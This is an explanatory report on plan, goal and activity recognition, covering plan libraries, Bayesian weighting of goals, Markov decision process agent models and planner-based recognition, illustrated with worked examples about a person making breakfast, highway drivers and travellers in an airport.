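# Plan recognition and its limits for modelling agents that act by Markov decision processes

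## What plan recognition infers from observed actions

Plan recognition is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with inferring an agent's goal or plan from its actions. Every problem in the field involves an actor and a recogniser, the person or computer program that observes the actor and draws the inference. Research began in the late 1970s, and since then people have built recognisers into tutoring software, dialogue systems, story-understanding programs and robots that work alongside humans. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, describes an early help program called WIZARD, which monitored the commands people typed into an operating system. If a user copied a file and then deleted the original, WIZARD inferred from the two commands that the user wanted the file to have a new name, and suggested renaming it as a more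 efficient method.

Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for researchers, use a more everyday example. Alice is making breakfast with the help of a robot. She will have either coffee, which needs a mug and ground beans, or juice, which needs a glass and pressed oranges. She will eat either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. If she takes a mug from the cupboard, the robot's designer might want the robot to infer what she is doing now (getting out a mug), what her goal is (coffee), what steps she will take to reach it (grind, brew, pour), or what she will do next, so that the robot can have the beans ready. One observation does not answer all such questions equally well, since the mug is good evidence about which drink she will have but almost no evidence about what she will eat.

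*The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) gives the definition that researchers still start from. A recogniser takes a sequence of actions, infers the goal the actor is pursuing, and organises the actions into a plan structure that shows which action serves which goal or subgoal. Taking the mug, for example, serves the subgoal of having something to pour coffee into, which serves the goal of having coffee. Schmidt and colleagues meant their system, BELIEVER, as a psychological theory of how people understand one another, and they ran experiments to build it. According to Blaylock, their subjects read a description of a sequence of actions and stopped at certain points to summarise what the actor was trying to do. They offered a single hypothesis even when the description fitted several, kept it sketchy where they lacked details ("John is getting something to eat"),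 and replaced it when a later action contradicted it. Most programs since then have instead started with many candidate plans and ruled some out as evidence arrived.

### Activity, goal and plan

Researchers took some time to notice that they were using one name for several problems. Mirsky and colleagues now distinguish three, which differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Task | Input | Output | In Alice's kitchen |
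|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor readings over time, such as video | A label for each stretch of time | "Taking a mug from the cupboard" |
| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of discrete symbols, usually names of actions | A goal, often with a probability | "Coffee", probably |
| Plan recognition | The same kind of sequence | A structure of steps already done and steps still to do, usually with the goal at its top | Mug taken; beans still to grind, coffee still to brew and pour |

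Freedman and Zilberstein distinguish three tasks in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*. Activity recognition infers what the agent is doing at the moment, plan recognition what it is doing overall, and goal recognition why it is doing it.

The same behaviour can be an action or a goal, depending on the level of description. In an example from the review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, going to the bakery is an action for somebody whose goal is to get bread, but a goal for somebody whose actions are leaving the house and walking down the street. Getting bread is in turn one of the actions involved in having lunch.

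A method's name is a poor guide to what it does, so it is safer to look at its output. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) still lists "plan recognition" and "intention recognition" as other common terms for goal recognition. Mirsky and colleagues advise against the term "intent recognition" because it has different meanings in philosophy, in the military and in everyday use. They also point out that Ramírez and Geffner's influential 2009 paper, "Plan recognition as planning", initially did goal recognition.

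A recognised plan helps with prediction because it already contains steps the actor has yet to take. A recognised goal contains no steps, so predicting Alice's next action from it requires an assumption about how she goes about getting coffee. Even a correct plan can leave much of a person's behaviour unexplained. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, imagines a recogniser that has a plan for getting food by buying it at a supermarket, and then receives the observation that the actor is walking to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan explains the trip to a supermarket, but not why she chose this one or why she is walking rather than driving. She may like walking, think the car park is full, or have all afternoon. Kautz raised the case as a difficulty for recognisers that look for a plan from which the observations follow logically.

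### The parts of a recognition problem

Mirsky and colleagues define a recognition problem by specifying an environment, an actor, a recogniser, and the relation between the actor and the recogniser. The environment consists of the possible states of the world, the possible starting states, the actions available in each state and their effects, and the goals an actor might have. The description of the actor is a set of assumptions about how someone with a given goal will choose, including whether she knows the environment, what she prefers, and whether she can work out the best plan. The description of the recogniser covers what it can sense, what it has to infer, and whether it can intervene, for instance by asking a question.

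Freedman and Zilberstein divide the same material into a knowledge base, a sequence of observations and a list of hypotheses. They include a fact about the actor in the knowledge base only if the recogniser knows or assumes it. Alice's beliefs about her kitchen, which may be wrong, are therefore not included automatically. *A Model Of Plan Inference*, a study of conversation, criticises earlier models for assuming that actor and observer hold identical beliefs about what actions do. Because of this assumption, the models often failed when someone asked a question that arose from a mistaken plan.

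The observations usually have gaps. The recogniser's sensors may miss certain actions, or a transcript may record only the main events. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing these gaps with the partial observability of a partially observable Markov decision process, where the actor cannot see the full state of the world. A robot with its back turned may miss what Alice does even though she knows exactly where the beans are, or it may see everything she does while she searches the wrong cupboard because she doesn't know where they are.

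Plan recognition problems also differ in the actor's attitude to the recogniser. In keyhole recognition the actor does not know or care that anyone is drawing inferences, while in intended recognition she arranges her behaviour so that the recogniser will understand it. Kautz credits both terms to work by Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981. Conversation is the standard case of intended recognition, and Blaylock illustrates it with a person who asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" The robot should answer with the time if the person has just looked at a bare wrist, but with the brand if he has been arguing with a friend about which watches robots wear. Adversarial recognition covers actors who try to hide their goals or to mislead. Blaylock found very little research on it in 2001, but by 2017 Masters and Sardina had published methods for choosing a route that conceals its destination for as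 long as possible.

Alice picking up a mug is stronger evidence of her goal in some of these settings than in others. If she is indifferent to the robot, she takes the mug because she needs it. If she wants to help the robot, she may take the mug out early and put it where the robot can see it. If she wants to fool the robot, she may pick up a mug on her way to the oranges, and a robot that assumes she is indifferent will confidently infer the wrong goal.

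### Weighing candidate goals

An action often fits several goals. In another of Kautz's examples, somebody gets a gun. Kautz's logical theory uses a plan library, a stored collection of the plans an actor might follow, and here the library contains two plans that include getting a gun, hunting and robbing a bank. The theory therefore supports the conclusion that the person is doing one or the other. It cannot account for hunters being more common than bank robbers, and Kautz called the ability to account for such differences a major strength of the probabilistic approach over his own.

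That approach rests on Bayes' rule. Write G for a candidate goal and O for the observed actions:

P(G|O) ∝ P(O|G) P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability of goal G before the recogniser observes any actions. P(O|G) is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with that goal would produce the observed actions O. Their product is proportional to P(G|O), the probability of the goal given the actions. The recogniser computes this product for every candidate goal and divides each by the total, so the results add up to 1.

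Invented figures for Alice show how this works. She has coffee on 60% of mornings and juice on 40%. When she wants coffee, she starts by taking a mug 90% of the time. When she wants juice, she starts with a mug only 5% of the time, because the glasses are dirty. The products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for coffee and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for juice. Dividing 0.54 by their sum, 0.56, gives a probability of about 96% that she wants coffee, given that she took a mug. If she had coffee on only 10% of mornings and juice on the rest, that probability would be about 67%.

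The 96% is relative to the list of candidate goals. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the recogniser receives a set of possible goals, exactly one of which is correct, but is not told which. If Alice wants the mug to hold her pencils, a recogniser whose list contains only coffee and juice will still output coffee. Freedman and Zilberstein note that defining the case where no listed goal is correct is much harder in recognition than in planning.

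The list and the prior are at least explicit, but the likelihood is harder to obtain. Nobody has a table of how often Alice takes a mug given each of her goals, let alone how often she would perform each possible sequence of twenty actions. The recogniser needs a theory of how a goal leads to behaviour, and this theory often comes from a model of sequential decision-making.

### Markov decision processes

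A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an agent that acts repeatedly, where each action affects what it can do later. It has a set of states, which for Alice might record where the mug is and whether there are ground beans, and a set of actions. Its transition probabilities, written P(s′|s,a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. If a grinder jams one time in ten, for example, using it leads to one of two states, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each step also has a reward, which may be negative and is then often called a cost. There is usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait, so an agent with a small γ cares mostly about the present. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

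A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it fails if a grinder jams, but a policy also covers that state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. In this report, the Q-value, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards.

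These totals stretch over a possibly endless future, but the Bellman equation reduces them to a single step:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

In words, the Q-value of an action in a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The value of a state is the Q-value of the best action in it. Because these values depend on one another, a computer can find them by starting with guesses and applying the equation repeatedly until they barely change.

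Suppose each action takes Alice 1 unit of effort, which is subtracted from the value of her drink, and coffee is worth 10 to her and juice 7. Pressing an orange gives her juice in one step, for a net value of 6. Coffee takes two steps, grinding the beans and brewing. Once the beans are ground, brewing is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Grinding works nine times in ten, and if the grinder jams, she is back where she started. With γ = 0.9, the Q-value of grinding is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × V), where V is the value of being at the start with unground beans. If grinding is her best action, V equals this Q-value, and both are 6.91. This is more than the 6 for juice, so if Alice always takes the better action, she grinds the beans.

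### From a goal to a model of the actor

Besides the fact that Alice likes coffee, the calculation used how much she likes it compared with juice, how patient she is, and how reliable she thinks the grinder is. If any of these were different, she might act differently.

| Alice | Q-value of grinding | Q-value of pressing an orange |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.91 | 6 |
| Less patient: γ is 0.7 | 5.09 | 6 |
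| Distrustful: believes the grinder works half the time | 5.75 | 6 |
| Less keen: coffee is worth 8 to her | 5.21 | 6 |

The last three Alices all press an orange, and the first may too if she is careless. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q-value), she would do so on about 29% of mornings if β were 1. A recogniser that sees any of the four at the juicer and reports the goal as "juice" is correct, but it cannot predict what she would do if somebody proved to her that the grinder never jams. The distrustful Alice would switch to coffee, since grinding would then be worth 7.1. The impatient one and the less keen one would go on pressing oranges.

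We can answer questions of this kind with a parameterised agent model. It takes a set of numbers, θ, and returns a policy P(a|s,θ), the probability that the actor takes each action in each state. θ describes the actor's rewards, her beliefs about the world, her discounting and the noise in her choices. Because θ describes the actor rather than a particular environment, the same θ gives a policy for any environment the model covers.

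Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a worked-out version. Their θ consists of a probability distribution for what the agent believes about the state of the world, a utility function for what it likes, the type of its discounting, the rate of that discounting and a number for choice noise. They apply Bayes' rule to all of it at once:

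P(θ|actions) ∝ P(actions|θ) P(θ)

This has the same form as the rule for goals, except that a full description of the agent replaces the single goal label. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) takes a similar approach with a simulated forager, whose parameters include its own, possibly wrong, assumptions about how the task works.

Other researchers estimate one component and fix the rest. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, discuss an earlier model for scoring students on interactive puzzles. In that model, rewards and transition probabilities are the same for everyone, and students differ only in β, which is interpreted as ability. Xu and Ji caution that β may then also reflect differences in goals, strategy or understanding of the task. For example, a student who misread the instructions could be scored as low in ability.

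Goal recognition requires the same kind of choice, though the reported result seldom shows it. To compute P(O|G) from an MDP, a recogniser must set a value for every part of θ: how much the goal is worth, what the actor believes, how patient she is, and how reliably she picks the better action. It may estimate or assume these values, and it then reports a probability for G. How much of θ does recognising a goal or a plan provide?

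## Matching actions to a library of known plans

The oldest way to recognise a plan is to search a plan library for plans that fit the actor's actions. This kind of recogniser doesn't need rewards or Q-values, because the library already lists what people do to get coffee or overtake a lorry. The difficulty is choosing among plans when several fit.

### The smallest set of plans

Kautz and Allen gave the approach its classic form in *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986). Goldman, Geib and Miller, in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013, first presented in 1999), credit it with framing the field's discussions ever since. Kautz and Allen's library is a hierarchy, with tasks that people do for their own sake at the top and the subtasks and actions that each task involves below it. The recogniser traces every observed action up to the top-level tasks it could belong to, then looks for the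 smallest set of these tasks that covers all the observations.

Goldman and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary space station. An astronaut can increase the power supply by opening panel 1 and starting generator B. She can raise the oxygen level by taking the same two steps and then starting the oxygen generator. To raise the temperature, she checks it and then turns up the thermostat. If she opens panel 1 and starts generator B, either of the first two tasks would explain both actions, so the recogniser concludes that she is increasing the power or raising the oxygen level. If she then checks the temperature, no single task explains all three actions. The smallest set of tasks that does consists of raising the temperature and one of the other two.

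Looking for the smallest set of plans stops the recogniser from explaining every action with a separate plan. But this method counts plans without considering how likely each one is, which is the weakness Kautz acknowledged with his example of hunters and bank robbers. Pynadath and Wellman (2013) repeat a similar example in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, a paper from 1995. Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport, either to take a trip or to bomb a plane. Each explanation contains one plan, so the method ranks them equally.

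Minimality can also select the wrong explanation. Suppose Jack's actions fit either a single plan that one person in a thousand has, or a combination of two unrelated plans, each of which three people in ten have. Minimality selects the single plan, even though the combination's prior probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, ninety times that of the single plan. Bayes' rule avoids this mistake, but it still ranks explanations with fewer plans higher when all plans are about equally common, because each additional independent plan multiplies the prior by another number below 1.

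### Parsing behaviour

In 1990 Vilain showed that a grammar could represent some plan libraries of the kind Kautz and Allen used. A grammar rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of others. For example, a sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and making juice becomes fetching oranges and pressing them. Recognising a plan then means parsing the actions, or finding a tree of rules with the observed actions as its leaves. Vilain used the comparison to study how hard Kautz and Allen's problem is for a computer. Goldman and colleagues explain why an ordinary parser is poorly suited to behaviour. Many tasks have steps that can go in any order, and a grammar needs a separate rule for each order, so six unordered steps need 720 rules. People also interleave their tasks. Alice may grind coffee beans after fetching the cream cheese and before spreading it, but a grammar of this kind can't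 represent her starting one task before finishing another.

Goldman and colleagues start instead from a simple model of how someone carries out plans. The actor chooses her goals and a method for each. They call the actions she could do next, because all the earlier steps are complete, the pending set. She picks one, and any steps this makes possible join the set. The recogniser works backwards from the actions to the goals and methods that could have produced them. It needs three kinds of probability: that the actor adopts a particular goal, that she chooses a particular method for it, and that she picks a particular action from the pending set. In their examples, they mostly treat the alternatives as equally likely.

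A small library for Alice's kitchen shows the method at work. All the probabilities are invented.

| Task | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drink: coffee | Take a mug; then grind beans and fetch milk from the fridge, in either order; then brew | 0.6 |
| Drink: juice | Take a glass; fetch oranges from the fridge; press them | 0.4 |
| Food: bagel | Fetch cream cheese from the fridge; spread it | 0.5 |
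| Food: cereal | Take a bowl; fetch milk from the fridge; pour it | 0.5 |

Alice has one drink and one kind of food, makes them in any order, and opens the fridge separately for each item. At every point she is equally likely to pick any of the pending actions. Before she does anything, coffee with a bagel and coffee with cereal each have a probability of 0.3, and the two combinations with juice have 0.2 each.

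She takes a mug. Only coffee involves a mug, so both juice combinations drop out. In each of the two coffee combinations, taking the mug was one of two possible first actions, so each has a weight of 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. The robot is now certain that the drink is coffee but has learned nothing about the food.

Then she opens the fridge with her back to the robot, so it cannot see what she takes out. If she is having a bagel, three actions were pending: grinding beans, fetching milk and fetching cream cheese. Two of these involve the fridge, so the bagel explanation splits into one in which she is fetching milk and one in which she is fetching cream cheese.

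| Explanation | Weight | What she could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and a bagel; the fridge was for milk | 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05 | Grind beans, fetch cream cheese |
| Coffee and a bagel; the fridge was for cream cheese | 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05 | Grind beans, fetch milk, spread cream cheese |
| Coffee and cereal; the fridge was for milk | 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05 | Grind beans, take a bowl |

The three explanations have equal weight, so the probability of a bagel has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability that she grinds beans next is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, or about 44%. Kautz and Allen's method, with coffee, juice, bagel and cereal as the top-level tasks, would return coffee alone. Fetching milk for the coffee explains why Alice went to the fridge, so the method doesn't need to assume that she is making anything to eat.

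Here two explanations became three, but in a larger library the number can grow much faster. If each of ten actions could serve any of three plans, there are up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. PHATT, a recogniser that Geib and Goldman developed from this model of execution, stores a collection of partly completed plan trees. When it receives a new action, it searches each tree for unfinished subgoals to which it can attach a fragment ending in that action. If it finds several, it makes several versions of the explanation. Other researchers reduced the computation by returning less information. According to *SLIM* (2017), a later system called YAPPR is more efficient but returns only a probability distribution over goals. Kabanza and colleagues extended YAPPR to calculate upper and lower bounds on those probabilities, which let them discard unpromising plans, but their program also returns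 only goals.

Because the model follows the plan through time, an action that the actor has not taken also counts as evidence. After the astronaut opens panel 1 and starts generator B, Goldman and colleagues' program assigns a probability of 64% to each of two goals, increasing the power and raising the oxygen level. (She may be pursuing both, so the figures need not add up to 100%.) She then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat, passing up two opportunities to start the oxygen generator. This raises the probability of the power goal to 83% and lowers that of the oxygen goal to 31%. The size of this change depends on the assumption that she picks pending actions at random. If she always deals with the temperature first, the delay is not evidence against the oxygen goal. An actor's priorities would belong in the third kind of probability, where the program uses equal chances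 instead.

The recogniser can also help the actor without treating its own actions as evidence of her plan. In another of their examples, an action fits two plans equally well, and each has a probability of 67%. If the actor then takes a step found only in the first plan, the probability of the second falls to 33%. If the recogniser takes that step for her, both stay at 67%, but it now expects her to continue from the new point in the plan. A robot that grinds Alice's beans should not treat the ground beans as a sign that she wants coffee. However, the model does not represent the state of the world, so it cannot describe a grinder that jams. Goldman and colleagues list as a limitation that actions in the model therefore do not change that state.

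### Belief networks

A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, often drawn from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) uses rules to build such a network from a store of facts about the world, then evaluates it to find the most probable plans. The method was applied to story understanding, where the reader has to work out why a character did something. The network includes prior probabilities for the plans, so the trip comes out as more probable in Jack's case.

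Huber, Durfee and Wellman (2013, originally 1994) wanted robots to recognise one another's plans without anyone writing a second library for the purpose. In *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, they took plans written in a language that robots can execute and automatically converted them into belief networks. Each goal becomes a variable, with arrows to the actions that serve it. Arrows also link each action to the next, and extra variables represent the conditions under which a plan applies and the chance that an observer mistakes one action for another.

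An executable plan contains no probabilities, since a robot does not need them to carry it out. Huber and colleagues suggest taking the probabilities from somebody's judgement, from a count of how often an action appears among those that achieve a goal, or from a count from actual runs. Where nothing is known, they assign the alternatives equal probabilities.

Their example is a military patrol in which two agents take turns, one moving to the next stop and finding cover while the other watches for danger. When agent B arrives at the next stop, the network gives a 69% probability that it is in the middle of its move and 11% that it has finished. If B then goes into cover, the probability that it has finished rises to 83%. If B instead goes off in another direction and enters some foliage, the network gives only a 3% probability that B is not hiding and a 64% probability that it has detected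 an enemy. Agent A thus learns something about what B has seen, not just about its goal, because the library contains a rule that agents hide when they have sighted an enemy, and the network applies this rule in reverse, from hiding to sighting.

### What the traffic models contain about a driver

Pynadath and Wellman built this kind of reasoning into a general framework. In their view, a plan differs from other patterns because a rational agent constructs it from beliefs, preferences and capabilities. If we learn that Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation, we should revise our view of what he wants, what he knows about airport security and what he can do. The presence of a diplomat on his flight affects his choice of plan only if he believes the diplomat is there. Their network therefore runs from the state of the world to the agent's mental state, then to the plan, the actions and their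 effects, which comes close to a parameterised agent model.

Pynadath and Wellman then applied the framework to drivers on a three-lane highway, leaving out most of the mental state. They assumed that a driver perceives the road perfectly, so his beliefs match the facts and need no separate variables. They also assumed that he knows all the available manoeuvres and how each would satisfy his preferences. The remaining mental variables are his intended exit and target speed, both hidden from the recogniser. Tables give the probability of each manoeuvre, and are based partly on the driving model of the BATmobile, an automated taxi project. For example, if a driver is below his target speed, has a car in front of him and has a clear lane to his left, the table gives a high probability that he will pass on the left.

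Suppose we are in the middle lane and the car behind us moves into the right lane. The network gives a probability of 64% that its driver is just changing lanes and 35% that he is passing us, because drivers in the model prefer to pass on the left. If a car to our left would block him, the probability of a pass rises to 53%, or to 61% if the road is otherwise clear. His action is the same in all three cases, but the probabilities change because the blocked lane changes which plan would have made sense for him. A method that only matches actions to plans would miss this.

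In 2000 the same two researchers replaced the network with a grammar. In *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, Pynadath and Wellman (2013) let the probability of each rule depend on the current state, which includes both the road and the driver's mind. One rule expands "drive" into "pass, then drive". Its probability is low if the car in front is already going faster than the driver likes or if his exit is near, and higher if he is aggressive. In the grammar, a driver who has decided to move left waits until it is safe, and may abandon the manoeuvre if the car in front moves out of the way.

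The recogniser observes 12 of the state's 15 features. The other three are mental (preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness) and hidden from it. A standard network for the same problem would have to keep track of more than 10²⁵ probabilities. The specialised algorithm completes a full cycle of inference in one second on a workstation of the time, largely because the three hidden features have only 18 possible combinations. The computation it needs grows with the square of that number, which itself grows exponentially as hidden features are added, so a richer description of the driver's mind quickly requires too much computation.

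This limits what the grammar can represent about preferences and beliefs. Pynadath and Wellman acknowledge that it cannot practically handle arbitrary utility functions, so preferences have to come from a short list of goals or types. The recogniser infers which exit the driver wants and how aggressive he is, but the rules fix in advance what an aggressive driver does. The grammar represents beliefs even less fully. A driver sometimes fails to notice his exit, and the grammar models this as a small probability that he starts to pass another car when the exit is right there. The probability is the same whether he missed the sign or is convinced that his exit is the next one. In the second case he will keep driving as though he has a mile left, but the grammar evaluates the probability afresh each time and cannot carry the mistake forward.

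### A library of policies

Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, put policies in the library instead of sequences of steps. An ordinary hidden Markov model describes something that moves through a chain of hidden states, each of which produces a noisy observation. In the abstract version, a hierarchy of policies replaces the chain. A policy for leaving a building might select a policy for reaching the east door, which selects individual movements. The recogniser infers which policies are being followed at each level. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2002), in *Hierarchical monitoring of people's behaviors in complex environments using multiple cameras*, used the model to follow people through a large indoor space.

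Because the library holds policies, the recogniser can still predict what somebody will do after stepping aside to let a trolley pass. The model also looks much more like a Markov decision process than a grammar does. But a policy is the solution to a decision problem, and the library stores it without the rewards that made it worth following. Two people may have identical policies of heading for the east door, one because it is nearest to her bus stop and the other because the west door is heavy. The recogniser would give both the same label, although moving the bus stop would affect only the first.

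### When the road closes

The most informative library recognisers return a labelled plan tree, showing which steps are complete and which remain, and a probability for the next action. The traffic models add a few facts about the driver. All of these outputs depend on a link from plan to action that somebody wrote by hand or counted from data, and the link describes behaviour in the circumstances that person had in mind.

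Suppose the recogniser has correctly inferred that two drivers want exit 12 and like to drive at 65 miles an hour. They have driven identically so far, but then exit 12 closes. One driver is in a hurry, so she leaves at exit 11 and takes side streets. The other dislikes city driving, so she continues to exit 13 and comes back. To predict what either will do, the recogniser would need to know how much she minds a delay compared with traffic lights, and whether she has heard about the closure. Adding a rule for closed exits or counting what drivers did at earlier closures could give the proportion who choose each route, but not which route a particular driver will choose. The same work would also have to be repeated for a flooded road or a new toll.

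*Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) criticises most earlier systems for relying on a complete set of stored plans, and notes that they fail when the actor does something new.

A library nevertheless has advantages over a model of an ideal decision-maker, because a lot of behaviour follows a procedure or a habit. Goldman and colleagues designed theirs for operators handling industrial crises, who follow written procedures rather than working out the best response. These operators also glance at the temperature when idle, so the model allows an action to have no further purpose. Huber and colleagues' patrol works because both agents have the same training. Drivers who don't signal when they begin to pass are unlikely to signal when they move back, and the traffic network includes an arrow for this link. A model that only minimised journey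 time would predict none of these things. One could add a reward for following the manual or for consistent signalling, but the size of that reward would have to come from watching people, as the library's probabilities do.

The case for a library is therefore strongest where people follow a set procedure and weakest where they have to improvise. To handle improvisation, the 1990 work proposed supplying the recogniser with new planning information on demand. Later researchers extended this idea by using a planner to generate the plans.

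## Using a planner to compare candidate goals

A planner is a program that uses a model of the available actions to search for a sequence of them that leads from a starting situation to a goal. When exit 12 closes, a planner with an updated map can find another route, whereas somebody has to add a rule to a plan library. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, an action model and a list of candidate goals. The model gives each action's required conditions, the facts it makes true or false, and its cost. For example, brewing coffee requires a mug and ground beans, uses up the beans and has a cost of one step.

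The planner generates plans only when the recogniser needs them, so nobody has to foresee every way of getting coffee. It also handles combined goals. If Alice might want coffee and a bagel, the recogniser gives the planner both as a single goal, and the planner may find that one trip to the fridge is enough to get both the milk and the cream cheese. With a plan library, somebody would have to specify how the two plans fit together.

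In the 2009 method, a goal stays on the list only if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with others in between. In one of the paper's examples, someone starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observations are a move from A to B and a later move from F to G. Some optimal routes to I and K include both moves, but no optimal route to C does, so the method rules out C.

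To test a goal G, the recogniser compares c(G), the minimum cost of a plan that achieves G, with c(G,O), the minimum cost of such a plan that also fits the observations O. It keeps G only if the two are equal. This works only if the actor follows a minimum-cost plan. If Alice goes back for her keys, the method may eliminate every goal, including the right one.

### What it would cost to act differently

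A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test with a probability. For each goal, the planner now finds c(G,O) and also c(G,not-O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without fitting the observations. To distinguish the two kinds of plan, they add markers to the action model. Each observed action switches on its own marker, but only if the marker for the previous observed action is already on. A plan that reaches the goal fits the observations exactly when it ends with the last marker on. An ordinary planner can find both costs with two calls per goal.

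The method assumes that an actor is more likely to follow a cheap plan than an expensive one. Given G, it makes the probability of behaviour that fits the observations proportional to exp(−β × c(G,O)), and the probability of behaviour that doesn't fit proportional to exp(−β × c(G,not-O)). The two must add up to 1, which gives

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ = c(G,not-O) − c(G,O)

Δ is the extra cost to the actor of reaching the goal without doing what the recogniser saw her do. If Δ is large, the observed behaviour is what we would expect from someone with that goal, and if it is negative, her behaviour cost more than the goal required. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann choice rule, but it compares two whole plans rather than the actions available in one state.

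Suppose Alice leaves home and turns into Mill Lane. She is going either to the bakery (goal A) or to the station (goal B), and the two are equally likely beforehand. We measure each route by its travel time in minutes.

| | Goal A: bakery | Goal B: station |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route through Mill Lane, c(G,O) | 6 | 9 |
| Cheapest route that avoids it, c(G,not-O) | 8 | 7 |
| Δ | 2 | −2 |
| Likelihood if β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
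| Likelihood if β = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The likelihoods in each row are also the posterior probabilities, because the priors are equal and the likelihoods happen to add up to 1. The bakery has a probability of 88% if β is 1, but only 55% if β is 0.1. This difference comes entirely from β, which the recogniser's designer chose, and not from anything about Alice. Learning β from Alice would mean watching how often she takes the longer way to places we know she is going. The right value also depends on the units, since with costs in seconds β would have to be 1/60 to give the same answer as 1 does with minutes. When the priors are unequal, β can change which goal is more probable. If Alice goes to the station on 60% of mornings and the bakery on the rest, the bakery has a probability of 83% with β at 1 and 45% with β at 0.1.

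Ramírez and Geffner use an example to justify considering a plan that Alice did not follow. A person on a grid can move only up, down or sideways, and her first move is up. One possible goal is straight above her, and two others are above her and off to the left and right. Moving up is on a shortest path to all three goals, so comparing c(G,O) with c(G) can't separate them. Only the middle goal would have required a detour if she had started sideways, so comparing c(G,O) with c(G,not-O) makes that goal the most likely.

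The method takes a shortcut that can distort the probabilities. A goal may have many plans, and strictly the recogniser should add up the probabilities of all those that fit the observations. Instead, it compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If four plans tie for the lowest cost and one of them fits, the likelihood should be about 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2. The error is small when each of the two plans has a much lower cost than the others in its group, which is seldom true on a street grid.

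### Recovering a hidden goal

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems, including working out which of 20 words someone is spelling with lettered blocks and which servers a hacker is attacking. For each problem they picked a hidden goal, generated a plan for it, and gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions. The hidden plans were the shortest possible in four of the sets but not in the other two. They gave all goals equal priors and measured each plan by its number of actions.

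With a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, the hidden goal was among the top-ranked goals in at least 75% of problems in every set when the recogniser had 10% of the actions, and in all problems once it had half. Several goals can tie for first place. In the word problems, an average of six of the 20 words tied when the recogniser had 10% of the actions.

These results also show how much the method relies on accurate costs. The guaranteed planner took 20 to 35 minutes for each word problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but it never ranked the hidden word first when given 10% of the actions, and did so in only 73% of problems when given the complete plan. When the fast planner had four minutes to keep improving its plans, its results nearly matched those of the guaranteed planner.

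However, the scores are no evidence about β. With equal priors, every positive β ranks the goals in the same order, because the likelihood always rises with Δ. A recogniser that is 88% sure of the bakery would get the same score as one that is 55% sure, though the difference matters a lot for a robot deciding whether to start grinding beans.

### Cheaper comparisons

Calling the planner twice per goal is slow if the recogniser has to update its answer after every observation. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) returned to the simpler difference c(G,O) − c(G) and used it in the later formula. The recogniser can compute c(G) once, before the first observation. They proved that this gives the same result under all but one set of conditions, and report that it takes less than half the time.

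The two formulas differ only when the observations lie on a cheapest plan and every plan that avoids them costs more. Otherwise, some cheapest plan avoids the observations, so c(G) equals c(G,not-O) and the formulas agree. Alice and the bakery meet the condition for a difference. The simpler difference is 0 for the bakery and 2 for the station, so with β at 1 the bakery's probability is 81% instead of 88%. In the grid example, the simpler difference leaves all three goals tied.

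For navigation, Masters and Sardina found a way to reduce the computation much further. In their example, airport security staff want to know which gate a traveller is heading for as she wanders about buying a newspaper and a coffee. The distance she has already walked is the same whichever gate she wants, so it doesn't affect how the gates rank, and the recogniser needs only her entry point and present position. Suppose gate 5 is 400 metres from the door and gate 9 is 500 metres from it. If she is now 250 metres from gate 5 and 300 from gate 9, she has come 150 metres closer to gate 5 and 200 metres closer to gate 9, so gate 9 is more likely even though gate 5 is nearer.

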